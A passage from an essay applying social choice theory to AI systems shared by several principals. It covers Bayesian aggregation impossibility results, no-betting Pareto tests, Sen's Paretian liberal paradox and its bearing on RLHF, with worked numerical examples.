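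Cases like these are easy to construct. Suppose Alice and Bob both expect the cake to be red, but Alice thinks this is 90 percent likely and Bob thinks it is 80 percent likely. They agree that a separate spinner has a 60 percent chance of landing on blue. Alice then thinks it more likely than not (54 percent) that the cake is red and the spinner lands on blue, while Bob thinks it less likely than not (48 percent). So both would rather give Alice the cake in that event and Bob the cake otherwise than do the reverse. Mongin shows that any difference in two people's probabilities is enough to produce such a case, provided they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and events can be divided finely enough.

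Mongin also applies the argument to cases where nobody disagrees about the facts. In another version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. One group wants the old ways gone but regrets the convenience, because people who are better off will demand a say in politics. The other group wants the convenience but regrets losing the old ways. Both groups favor the bridge on balance, and Mongin again sees no reason for the planner to endorse their agreement. This seems too strict for a shared AI, whose principals usually want different things and will often accept a compromise for different reasons. Nobody in this version is wrong about what the bridge will do, whereas somebody must be wrong when beliefs conflict.

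### A planner with beliefs of its own

A planner with one set of probabilities and one utility function, as decision theory prescribes for a rational person, cannot in general respect the unanimous preferences of people who hold different beliefs. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved a version of this for groups that form their beliefs only from members' beliefs and their values only from members' values. If such a group also accepts whatever beliefs its members share, and always makes Pareto-optimal choices, it must take its beliefs from a single member. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, found that a planner with one set of probabilities and one utility function can generally satisfy the weak Pareto principle only if one person is a dictator, and cannot satisfy the strong principle.

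The cake example shows why. By the geometric argument behind Harsanyi's theorem, a planner who respects the Pareto principle scores each policy by adding w₁ times Alice's expected utility to w₂ times Bob's. Alice gives red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, so what the policy does with a red cake adds

0.9w₁U₁ + 0.1w₂U₂

to its score, and what it does with a green cake adds

0.1w₁U₁ + 0.9w₂U₂

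A planner with one utility function must trade Alice's utility against Bob's at the same rate whatever the cake's colour. But the ratio of her weight to his is 9w₁ to w₂ for a red cake and w₁ to 9w₂ for a green one. These ratios are equal only if w₁ or w₂ is zero, in which case the planner ignores Alice or Bob. The strong Pareto principle requires both w₁ and w₂ to be positive, so no such planner can satisfy it.

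Critch and Russell's robot avoids the problem because it keeps each principal's beliefs separate and lets the rate of exchange depend on the colour. Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that a planner can always satisfy the Pareto principle by adding up people's expected utilities in this way. He doesn't accept this as a solution, because the planner then has no definite beliefs of its own.

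If the starting weights are equal, we can describe the robot as thinking that red and green are equally likely, and as favouring Alice nine to one if the cake is red and Bob nine to one if it is green. We can also describe it as 90 percent sure of red, like Alice. In that description, it cares the same amount about Alice whatever the colour, but 81 times as much about Bob if the cake is green as if it is red. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so we cannot infer from the robot's behaviour how likely it thinks red is.

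This has a practical drawback. Even if the designers also gave the robot a model that predicted cake colours far better than Alice or Bob can, the recursion would not use it unless the two of them revised their own beliefs in response.

The impossibility can arise even when people don't have exact probabilities. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon studied people who each consider a range of probabilities plausible, and found that a planner can give everyone a positive weight as long as the ranges overlap. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people find some probabilities more plausible than others. The planner must then ignore somebody unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible.

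Suppose Alice thinks the chance of red is between 40 and 70 percent, most plausibly 55, and Bob thinks it is between 35 and 65 percent, most plausibly 50. Their ranges overlap a good deal, but if plausibility comes in degrees, the planner has to ignore one of them. The theorem assumes that each person cares about something that matters to nobody else, as Bob does about olives. It assumes little about the planner, who may leave some options unranked and even have intransitive preferences.

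### Narrower versions of the Pareto principle

For the planner to have beliefs of its own, the Pareto principle must cover fewer cases. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome, such as tossing a fair coin for the cake. They prove that the planner's utilities and probabilities are then each weighted sums of people's own. With equal weights, the robot would put the chance of red at 50 percent, value the bet at 15 for each principal and split the cake. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) shows that a group that also wants to update its beliefs consistently on new evidence must combine people's probabilities geometrically, by multiplying powers of them instead of averaging them.

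*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) considers people who withhold judgment. In its example, two politicians compare the status quo, worth 0 to each, with a reform. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to the first politician and −70 to the second, and in the other state these values are reversed. Both politicians consider any probability from 20 to 80 percent plausible for either state. If the state in which a politician benefits has a probability of 80 percent, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to that politician, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform.

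The politicians' utilities from the reform add up to −40 in both states, so a planner that weights them equally must prefer the status quo, even though neither politician is willing to say it is better. Their shared reluctance is another case of spurious unanimity, because each relies on a different probability despite having the same range of beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that a planner that always respects such reluctance usually has to ignore the wishes of everyone but one person.

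They propose respecting unanimity only when everyone ranks the possible outcomes the same way. The planner can then give weight to everyone's wishes, and it cannot discard a probability that everyone finds plausible. The restricted rule would apply to Alice and Bob's choice between two bakeries if both wanted the same cake and disagreed only about which bakery was more likely to deliver it. It does not apply to the bet, because they want opposite outcomes.

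Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test for bets. A change passes if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would all still prefer it given some single belief, which none of them has to hold. The test is meant to allow risk sharing but exclude pure bets. In one of their examples, a computer scientist has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million investment if it fails. She is 90 percent sure of success but won't risk her own money. An investor who puts the chance at 30 percent offers to provide the million in return for half the profit. Both would want the deal at any probability of success above one sixth, so it passes even though they disagree about the probability.

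Whether a bet passes depends on the alternative it is compared with. The cake bet fails when the alternative is splitting the cake, since p can't be both above two thirds and below one third. But it passes when the alternative is the fight that Alice and Bob would have without a robot, because the fight is worth 10 to each and the bet is worth 15 to each if red and green are equally likely.

*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test that requires everyone to gain under each person's beliefs. The bet is worth only 3 to Alice under Bob's beliefs, so it fails this test even as a replacement for the fight.

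| Change | Do both gain by their own beliefs? | By some shared belief? | By each person's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From splitting the cake to betting | yes | no | no |
| From fighting over the cake to betting | yes | yes | no |
| From no company to the investor's deal | yes | yes | yes |

Under the no-betting test, the bet no longer counts as an improvement on splitting the cake. This removes the objection to splitting it but does not forbid the robot to carry out the bet, so a designer may choose either policy.

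The test also has an advantage for a shared AI whose principals might lie about their beliefs because, as Gilboa and colleagues point out, we can look for a shared belief knowing only the principals' utilities, not their actual beliefs. A principal could still lie about utilities. Gilboa and Samuelson also warn in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people who don't assign exact probabilities.

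All this assumes that beliefs differ from tastes in a way that matters. Gilboa and colleagues compare two people who swap an apple for a banana with two people who bet on the price of oil. The equations are the same in both cases, but one person can like apples and another bananas without either being mistaken, whereas one of the bettors will turn out to be wrong. Some decision theorists regard probabilities as only a summary of a person's choices, so they see no difference between the two trades. Gilboa and colleagues reply that we ask experts how likely something is and criticise people for wishful thinking, but we don't ask experts what our own tastes should be. In ordinary life, then, we treat beliefs as open to correction, which seems a good enough reason for a planner to do so too.

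### Consent, and the loser's wish to leave

The obvious defence of the bet is that Alice and Bob chose it, so a robot that splits the cake anyway overrides them both. Under Critch and Russell's assumptions, they knew when they chose it that they disagreed, and each had already revised their own beliefs as far as they wished in response to the other's.

Mongin's essay distinguishes what people decide from what they prefer, which supports this defence. Voters may, for tactical reasons, unanimously elect a president whom some of them like least, and the result is legitimate because they chose it. Mongin thinks that spurious unanimity probably raises a problem for democratic decisions, but not one that calls into question people's right to make them. So if Alice and Bob sign an agreement to bet, their signatures give the robot a reason to carry it out that their matching preferences do not. This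 defence does not cover an AI that infers what people believe and places bets for them without asking.

The defence is strongest where a gamble affects only one person. Suppose Alice has half a cake of her own and can exchange it for a whole one that she gets only if the shared cake is red. By her beliefs, the exchange raises her expected utility from 20 to 27, and it does not affect Bob. A planner that puts the chance of red at 50 percent would value the gamble at 15 and refuse the exchange. The no-betting test would allow it, because only Alice is involved and her belief supports it.

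Nakamura shows that this conflict is general, so spurious unanimity isn't the only source of the impossibility. The impossibility remains even if the planner respects unanimity only about outcomes that are certain, provided it also defers to each person on choices that affect nobody else, such as the colour of their shirt. A planner with exact probabilities would need to share Alice's beliefs to defer to her about her cake, and Bob's to defer to him about his.

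Consent carries less weight if the principals have not shared what they know. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn of many black balls and a few white ones, put it back, and tell nobody what they saw. An observer asks both how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white, each expects that the other drew black and says an even number is unlikely. The observer can infer from their answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even. If the two people heard each other's answers, they would realise this too. Critch and Russell's assumptions exclude such cases, but the builders of a real system would have to make sure that the principals had shared their information.

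Even a well-informed principal may not accept losing. If the cake is red, the bet gives Bob nothing, whereas fighting over it would give him 10. If either of them can start a fight after seeing the colour, whoever loses will do so, and the bet is worth only 10 to each, less than they would get by splitting the cake. Critch and Russell leave for future work the case where principals keep some control over the AI once it is running. Two nations that share an AI would probably insist on such control.

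Smaller stakes can help. Suppose a quarter of a cake is worth 12, as before, and three quarters is worth 26. The robot could give the winner three quarters and the loser one quarter. Each principal would then expect 0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 12 = 24.6, which is less than the 27 from the full bet but more than the 20 from splitting the cake. The loser would get 12, so would have no reason to fight. Both would still prefer the full bet beforehand, but they can have it only if something stops the loser from backing out.

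## Sen's theorem: unanimity against individual rights

The cake bet is a problem for unanimity because Alice and Bob disagree about the facts. Unanimity can also conflict with individual rights when everyone knows exactly what each option involves. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that no rule for ranking a group's options can always respect unanimous preferences, let at least two people decide one personal matter each, and leave the group with a best option. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cited this work among its reasons for awarding Sen the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics (Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*).

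One of Sen's examples of a personal matter is whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, quotes Sen's view that society should leave this to you, even if most people are "nosey enough" to want you on your back. Under majority rule, those people could outvote you. More surprisingly, a unanimity rule can also conflict with your right to decide, even though it applies only when you agree with everyone else.

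### One copy of a book

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

Suppose each of them has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. If the choice is between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Prude's, and he prefers nobody. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, the decision is Lewd's, and he prefers to read. So Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading, which ranks above Prude reading. But Prude and Lewd both prefer Prude reading to Lewd reading, so unanimity puts the last of these options above the first. The ranking goes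 round in a circle, and there is an objection to every option:

| Option | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | first | third | Lewd has a right to read, and wants to |
| Prude reads | second | first | Prude has a right not to read, and doesn't want to |
| Lewd reads | third | second | both would rather Prude read |

Retellings of the story give the two men different motives. In Chang's, the thought of Lewd enjoying the book distresses Prude, and Lewd looks forward to Prude's discomfort. In Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), Prude fears that Lewd might misbehave after reading the book, and Lewd hopes that it will educate Prude. The cycle is the same in both versions because the theorem's conditions involve only how people rank the options, not their reasons.

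### The conditions of the theorem

Each option is a complete description of society, so two options can be identical except for whether Prude reads a book. A rule for group decisions turns everyone's rankings of the options into one ranking for the group. Sen requires the rule to meet four conditions.

*Unrestricted domain* means that the rule must work whatever rankings people have. The *weak Pareto principle* requires the group to rank x above y if everyone prefers x to y. *Minimal liberalism* requires at least two people to each be decisive over at least one pair of options. A person is decisive over a pair if, whenever that person prefers one of the two options, the group ranks it higher, no matter what anyone else wants. Finally, any finite list of options must contain a best one, which the group ranks at least as high as every other option on the list. A complete ranking meets this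 requirement if it has no cycles.

Minimal liberalism has to give rights to two people because a dictatorship could satisfy the other conditions while giving rights to one. This is still a very small demand, and Geist (2009), in slides titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, shows that the proof needs each right to work in only one direction. It is enough that Prude can refuse to read the book and Lewd can insist on reading it.

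The formal condition does not require the protected pairs to concern personal matters. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) gives the example of state surveillance. If that were the issue, minimal liberalism would give at least two people dictatorial power over some part of it. Few people would regret having to give up that power. The theorem is troubling only where the options include personal matters, such as what somebody reads.

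Sen assumes less about the group's ranking than Kenneth Arrow did in his earlier impossibility theorem. Arrow required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). Sen does not need this in general, although a decisive person does settle a protected pair regardless of how anyone ranks the other options. Arrow also required the group's ranking to be fully transitive, so that if the group is indifferent between x and y and between y and z, it must be indifferent between x and z. Sen requires only that there be a best option. Geist points out that Arrow's other conditions are consistent with this weaker requirement, so adopting it avoids Arrow's impossibility but not Sen's. Sen does assume more about individual power, since minimal liberalism is stronger than Arrow's condition that nobody be a dictator.

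If we also drop the demand for a best option, the remaining conditions are compatible, as long as no two people have rights over the same pair. The group can then compare any two options but has no overall winner, which doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to do with the book. As Geist explains, the problem returns if we restate the conditions as limits on what the group may choose. The group may not choose an option if everyone prefers another available one, or if someone with a right over the two prefers the other. These limits rule out all three options in the table.

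### The general proof

The example doesn't depend on anything peculiar to books. Suppose person i is decisive over x and y, person j is decisive over z and w, and the four options are all different. Because the rule must work for any rankings, we can choose these, from best to worst:

i: w, x, y, z

j: y, z, w, x

The group's ranking then has to satisfy four requirements:

- w is above x, because both people prefer it.
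- x is above y, because i prefers it and is decisive.
- y is above z, because both people prefer it.
- z is above w, because j prefers it and is decisive.

So w is above x, x above y, y above z, and z above w, which means none of the four is best. If the group has more members, we can give them all i's ranking, and both unanimous preferences remain unanimous.

The two protected pairs might also overlap. If they share one option, there are three options in total, and Prude and Lewd's rankings produce the cycle. If both people are decisive over the same pair, any disagreement about it produces a contradiction. These cases cover every possibility, so the theorem follows.

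The four-option rankings come from an example by Julian Blau, which Suzumura calls the Two Meddlers Case. The options over which i is decisive, x and y, are next to each other in i's ranking, while the options over which j is decisive are at the top and bottom, in the opposite order to the one j wants. In this sense i cares more about j's choice than about i's own. The same is true of j's ranking, and of the rankings in Sen's example. Prude ranks the two options that Lewd is entitled to choose between first and last, and Lewd does the same with Prude's. Without such strong nosy preferences, Prude and Lewd would not agree that Prude should read the book.

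### If everyone cares only about their own life

Suppose each person cares only about what happens in their own personal sphere, and what happens in one sphere doesn't limit what can happen in another. Letting each person decide for their own sphere is then Pareto-optimal, in the strong sense as well as the weak one. Each person chooses the possibility they like best, and since the spheres are independent, all these choices can be carried out together. Everyone then gets their best possible outcome, so no alternative is better for anyone.

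Parikh points out that Sen's example lacks this independence, because at most one person can read the single copy. If Prude and Lewd both wanted to read it and neither cared what the other did, we couldn't carry out both choices. Letting people help themselves to something they share can also be wasteful even if nobody is nosy, as when Alice and Bob fight over the cake.

However, a shortage alone does not produce Sen's cycle. Suppose again that people care only about their own spheres, and that each person's right covers only options that differ only in that person's sphere. Whenever a right or unanimity ranks one option above another, the higher option is then better for at least one person and worse for nobody, so a series of these rankings cannot form a cycle. Rights and unanimity may leave it open who gets the book, but they don't contradict each other.

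Nor would a second copy reconcile Prude and Lewd. Suppose they now have these rankings, from best to worst:

Prude: neither reads, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, both read

Lewd: both read, only Prude reads, only Lewd reads, neither reads

Prude prefers not to read the book, whatever Lewd does, and Lewd prefers to read it, whatever Prude does. If each decides for himself, only Lewd reads it, but both would prefer Prude to be the only reader. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does what is best for them whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had done the opposite. Their nosy preferences about each other's reading are therefore enough to cause the conflict, even when there are enough copies for both.

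Milder nosiness doesn't cause a cycle. In *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, Dougherty and Edward (2022) prove that none can arise if people's preferences about their own private attributes don't depend on anything else. Prude can wish that Lewd wouldn't read the book, as long as he would rather have Lewd read it than read it himself. Both men then prefer Lewd reading to Prude reading, so unanimity is consistent with their rights.

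Dougherty and Edward also calculate how often cycles occur under a much weaker assumption, which excludes no combination of preferences. The probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of attributes outside anyone's private sphere grows, because every extra attribute multiplies the number of options and one cycle among them is enough. But the calculation draws preferences at random, so we can learn little from it about how often real people are nosy enough to cause a cycle.

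### Rights that conflict with each other

Sen gives each person a right over only one pair of options, but most real rights cover many. If Alice may choose the colour of her bedroom walls, she should be able to choose it whatever colour Bob's are. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that rights this wide can conflict with each other even without the Pareto principle.

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose white or yellow for their own walls. Alice wants hers to match Bob's, and Bob wants his to be different from Alice's. If both rooms are yellow, Bob would rather have white walls. Once his are white, Alice would rather have white too. Bob then prefers yellow, and so does Alice once he has it, which brings us back to two yellow rooms. Whatever the colours, one of them wants to change their own walls and has the right to do so. This cycle doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree about anything.

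Suzumura credits Gibbard and the economist Michael Farrell with working out exactly when such conflicts are possible. They can occur if protected pairs belonging to more than one person form a closed loop, as the four combinations of wall colours do. If there is no loop, the rights are compatible with each other whatever people prefer. In Sen's example, Prude's pair and Lewd's pair share one option but form no loop, so the conflict arises only when the Pareto principle is added.

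Gibbard then considered a narrower right, which protects Alice's choice of white only if she prefers white walls whatever colour Bob has. Such rights never conflict with each other. A cycle would require Alice's walls to keep changing to colours she likes better and eventually return to their original colour, which is impossible if her ranking of colours is consistent and doesn't depend on Bob's walls.

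But even these rights can conflict with the Pareto principle. In Gibbard's example, one man wants his own bedroom and his neighbour's to be white. The neighbour wants both to be yellow, and each cares more about the other's room than about his own. If each paints his own room as he likes, both would prefer the colours swapped. Their rankings have the same pattern as Prude's and Lewd's when there are two copies of the book.

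### Which condition to doubt

Nobody seriously disputes the proof, but economists and philosophers disagree about which condition to give up. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces two main rounds of debate, in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1971 and in *Analyse & Kritik* in 1996. Restricting the domain is possible in principle, but Geist thinks it is hard to justify when such a small, ordinary example is enough to cause the conflict.

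Sen doubted the Pareto principle. Chang quotes his conclusion from 1976 that the theorem shows "the unacceptability of the Pareto principle as a universal rule". Sen accepted that there is something central in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer, but he objected to applying the principle mechanically, whatever people's reasons. In his example, Prude agrees to read the book to keep it away from Lewd, while Lewd wants Prude to read it. This resembles the version of Mongin's bridge in which people agree on the facts but want the bridge for opposite reasons. Sen's example is a better case against unanimity, though, because the agreement conflicts with specific rights. Sen only has to show that the agreement counts for less than Prude's right not to read a book he finds disgusting and Lewd's right to read one he would enjoy.

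Other writers draw the opposite conclusion. Peter Bernholz thought the proof shows only that liberalism is sometimes the wrong rule for a decision. Chang reports that Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell go much further, claiming that any standard which gives weight to something besides people's utilities will sometimes recommend a policy that is worse for everyone. They conclude that we should give such standards no weight at all. This doesn't follow because, as Chang argues, a theory can contain several principles and put the Pareto principle first, so that fairness matters only when people's preferences conflict.

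A third group objects to Sen's account of rights. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued in 1971 that liberals presume in favour of free choice only when the choice doesn't affect other people's welfare. If Lewd's reading upsets Prude, the presumption no longer applies, and there is no right for the Pareto principle to violate. Sen replied under the same title as his original paper, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971). He wrote that, on their definition, liberalism protects what you do only as long as nobody objects. It then requires nothing beyond the Pareto principle, and it doesn't cover privacy or the rights of minorities. Sen called it an "empty box". He seems to be right, since people rarely need a right to do things that bother nobody.

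Robert Nozick's more serious objection is that rights do not belong in a group's ranking at all. In his view, people settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and the group ranks the possibilities that remain. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992), in *Individual Rights Revisited*, similarly argue that Sen's definition often clashes with our intuitive idea of a right, and they describe rights by what each person is permitted to do. Alice and Bob's walls illustrate the difference. Each of them paints their own room, and nobody interferes with either of them. Yet if each is decisive over every pair of outcomes that differs only in their own walls, every possible result violates somebody's right.

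This removes the conflict among rights, but not the conflict between rights and unanimity. With two copies of the book, Prude leaves his unopened and Lewd reads his, as each is free to do. Yet both would have preferred that Prude read his copy and Lewd leave his unopened. Nozick can accept that outcome because he gives rights priority over the Pareto principle. Those who want to keep both rights and the Pareto principle need something more, such as Gibbard's proposal that people may waive their rights.

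Defining freedom differently does not necessarily help either. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a "republican" account of freedom, which he has compared with Sen's. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, finds that the two accounts are formally very similar and that republican freedom conflicts with the weak Pareto principle in much the same way.

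## What Sen's theorem rules out for a shared AI

Sen wrote about societies, but his proof requires only that several people rank the same options. It therefore also applies when the people are an AI's principals, the options are policies, and a designer has to write a rule that chooses a policy based on the principals' preferences. No such rule can, for every possible set of preferences, both choose a Pareto-optimal policy and guarantee two principals a personal sphere. Alice has a personal sphere if, for at least one pair of policies that differ only in some matter of her own, the AI never chooses the one she likes less when the other is available.

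Weak Pareto-optimality is enough to cause the conflict, so the strong version, which rules out more policies, cannot avoid it. Giving the principals utilities instead of rankings doesn't help, because the proof needs only three or four options ranked in a particular order, and utilities can represent any such order.

Sen's theorem doesn't affect a much weaker kind of unanimity. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which applies voting theory to AI systems with many stakeholders, calls unanimity the "most uncontroversial" principle, meaning only that the system should pick an option if it is everyone's favourite. That can't conflict with anyone's rights, because nobody would use a right to block their own favourite. The paper treats Pareto efficiency (another name for strong Pareto-optimality) as a stronger requirement, and Sen's theorem does affect that one. Prude and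 Lewd have different favourites, so the weaker principle doesn't apply to their case, but Pareto efficiency still rules out letting Lewd read the book.

The theorem shows that every rule fails for some preferences, but not that the two aims conflict for the preferences people actually have. In the story of the single book, each man can rank the three options in six ways if we ignore ties, which makes 36 combinations. If the robot can't toss coins, 34 of these leave at least one option that neither unanimity nor either man's right rules out. The exceptions are Prude and Lewd's own rankings, and the rankings they would have if they swapped attitudes. This shows how specific the preferences must be for the aims to conflict in this example, but not how often real people would have such preferences.

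Caring about other people doesn't by itself create a conflict between a liberal principle and the Pareto criterion either. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) distinguishes people's preferences from their interests, and describes communities in which a liberal principle based on Mill's approves exactly the same changes as the Pareto criterion. In one of these communities, a person's ranking of some of the options depends entirely on what is good for someone else.

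If the principals have the same beliefs, an AI can also easily defer to each of them on choices that affect nobody else, as Nakamura's liberalism condition requires. Such a choice changes only one term in a weighted sum of their utilities, so an AI that gives everyone a positive weight automatically sides with the person affected. But this doesn't protect Lewd's choice to read the book, because his reading it lowers Prude's utility.

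A designer who knows the principals' preferences can therefore check whether some policy satisfies both requirements. But if the AI will be sold to strangers, or used after its principals' preferences change, the designer can't promise in advance that such a policy will exist.

### Weights cannot protect a sphere

Suppose Prude and Lewd share a robot that holds the book, and give their first choice a utility of 2, their second 1 and their last 0. Prude's weight is w and Lewd's is 1 − w. (The calculations here and below are illustrations, not published results.)

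| Option | Prude | Lewd | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads | 2 | 0 | 2w |
| Prude reads | 1 | 2 | 2 − w |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |

If Prude's weight is below two thirds, the robot makes Prude read the book. If it is above two thirds, the robot keeps the book from both men. Lewd reading the book is the only outcome that respects both spheres, but the robot never chooses it because it always scores exactly 1 less than Prude reading the book. Giving Lewd more weight can therefore change whether Prude reads the book, but not whether Lewd does.

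The threshold depends on the utilities. If Prude only slightly minded reading the book and gave it a utility of 1.8, the option where nobody reads it would win only if his weight were above 0.91. If he loathed reading it and gave it 0.2, a weight above 0.53 would be enough. But the option where Lewd reads the book can't win under any utilities that fit the two rankings, because both men prefer that Prude read it.

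With equal weights, this scoring is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that the usual way of training language models on many people's comparisons amounts to this rule. So a system trained this way on the two men's rankings would favour making Prude read.

Randomising doesn't protect both men's rights. If a lottery gives Lewd some chance of reading, both men would prefer that chance to go to Prude reading instead, so a Pareto-optimal robot can randomise only between Prude reading and nobody reading. With either outcome, the robot overrides one of the men.

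*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that an AI making high-stakes decisions should be uncertain about its objective. The paper responds to theorems about population ethics in which plausible principles rank the options in a circle, but its argument also applies to Sen's circle. Suppose the AI assigns a probability to each possible ranking of the three options. Every ranking violates Prude's right, Lewd's right or unanimity, so the probabilities of these three violations add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more.

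If an AI assigns equal probability to the three rankings that each violate only one requirement, and then acts on one of them at random, each option has a one-third chance and each man has an expected utility of 1. If the AI instead had Prude read whenever it would have had Lewd read, each man's expected utility would rise to 4/3, so the AI still violates the Pareto constraint when it treats the three rankings equally.

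Eckersley also considers an AI that leaves some options unranked. It would have to leave at least two of the three pairs open, because any two of the rankings in the circle together contradict the third. Eckersley suggests, among other options, that the AI do nothing in such cases. But if a robot holds the book and does nothing, nobody reads it, which is Prude's favourite outcome.

### What a good forecast can buy

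If Prude and Lewd also have different beliefs, the one who predicts better can gain control over what the other reads. Under Critch and Russell's recursion, the robot multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what it has observed. The robot keeps the book from both men only if Prude's weight is more than twice Lewd's. If they start with equal weights, one observation that Prude thought more than twice as likely as Lewd did is enough. Two observations to which Prude gave 60 percent and Lewd 40 percent are also enough, because 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25.

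Suppose Prude thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain tomorrow and Lewd thinks there is a 20 percent chance. If it rains, Prude's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and Lewd's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The outcome where nobody reads the book then scores 0.5, compared with 0.45 if Prude reads it and 0.1 if Lewd does, so the robot locks the book away. If it stays dry, the robot makes Prude read it.

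Prude expects 1.5 from this arrangement and Lewd expects 1.6, each by his own beliefs. Letting Lewd read would give them 0 and 1, so both would rather let the weather decide than have each man control his own reading. This is harder to accept than the bet on the cake's colour, where Alice and Bob stake something they both have a claim to. Lewd's knowledge of the weather has nothing to do with whether he should be free to read a novel. If the principals were two countries and the book were a newspaper, the country with the better forecasters could gain a say over what the other's citizens read.

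### How nosy people have to be

Prude and Lewd each care more about the other's reading than about their own. In a group of two, nosiness has to be about that strong to cause a conflict, but in a large group it can be very slight. Suppose each of N principals has a habit of their own, such as a prayer, a diet or a taste in novels. Each gains 1 from following it and loses n whenever one other person follows theirs. Everyone is better off following their own habit whatever the others do, so if they all decide for themselves, each ends up with

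1 − n(N − 1)

If nobody follows their habit, each person gets 0, so everyone would rather nobody did once n(N − 1) is greater than 1. Below that point there is no conflict, because each person's habit adds more to the group's total utility than it takes away. Letting everyone act therefore gives the highest total and is Pareto-optimal.

For two people, the threshold is n = 1:

| Who follows their habit | Alice and Bob's utilities if n = 0.5 | Alice and Bob's utilities if n = 2 |
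|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 and −1 |
| Only Alice | 1 and −0.5 | 1 and −2 |
| Only Bob | −0.5 and 1 | −2 and 1 |
| Neither | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The AI can let both of them do as they like when n is 0.5, but not when n is 2, because both then prefer the last row to the first.

With 1,001 people, any n above 0.001 makes everyone worse off when all act than when none do. Suppose n is 0.002, so that each person cares 500 times as much about their own habit as about any one neighbour's. If everyone acts, each gets 1 − 0.002 × 1,000 = −1. A Pareto-optimal AI can let up to 500 people carry on. If 501 or more did, they would lose at least as much from each other's habits as they gained from their own, so stopping them all would leave nobody worse off and some people better off. The weights determine which people the AI leaves alone.

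Only some people need to be nosy. Suppose k people mind what others do and the rest care only about their own habits. If n(k − 1) is greater than 1, the k nosy people would all be better off if they all gave up their habits, and nobody else would be worse off. With 101 nosy people, n only has to exceed 0.01, however many tolerant people there are.

Two assumptions make the conflict look more likely than it probably is. The calculation adds up annoyance without limit, so the habits of a thousand strangers bother you a thousand times as much as one stranger's. If the total levels off below 1, no number of strangers is enough to create the conflict. The calculation also assumes that the people who would have to give something up also want others to stop. Vegetarians may dislike other people eating meat, but if the meat-eaters don't mind each other's dinners, banning meat makes them worse off,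 so it isn't a Pareto improvement.

The same arithmetic applies to pollution. If the habit is burning wood and n is the harm from one neighbour's smoke, the 1,001 people have a good reason to want a joint limit. Smoke and disapproval count the same under a Pareto constraint, because both enter it only as lower utility.

### Mishra on training from human feedback

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Mishra calls these people reinforcers and assumes they are representative of the model's users. Mishra concludes that no democratic form of RLHF can respect every user's private preferences, and that developers should build "narrowly aligned" models for particular groups.

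Mishra's example has two reinforcers and three possible outputs about a political party, X. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies that it is, and output 3 calls its agenda too complicated for either description. Reinforcer A strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal this, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 from best to worst. Reinforcer B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that a liberal would let B's preference decide between outputs 1 and 3 and between outputs 2 and 3, which gives the ranking 2, 3, 1. Mishra says that choosing one reinforcer's output breaks the Pareto condition.

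Mishra states Sen's theorem correctly, but Mishra's example contains no conflict between the Pareto condition and individual rights. Output 2 is B's favourite, so no other output is better for both reinforcers. It also respects both of the rights that Mishra describes. Both rights belong to B, while Sen's theorem needs two people with rights.

We can create a cycle by also letting A decide between outputs 1 and 2. Both reinforcers rank output 3 above output 1, A uses the new right to rank 1 above 2, and B uses B's right to rank 2 above 3. But A would then have a personal right to decide whether the model calls a party fascist or denies that it is, which is the most public part of the question.

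The other way is to copy Sen's rankings exactly. A's ranking already matches Prude's, so B would need Lewd's, which is 1, 2, 3. The reinforcer who most objects to calling the party fascist would then have to rank that output first.

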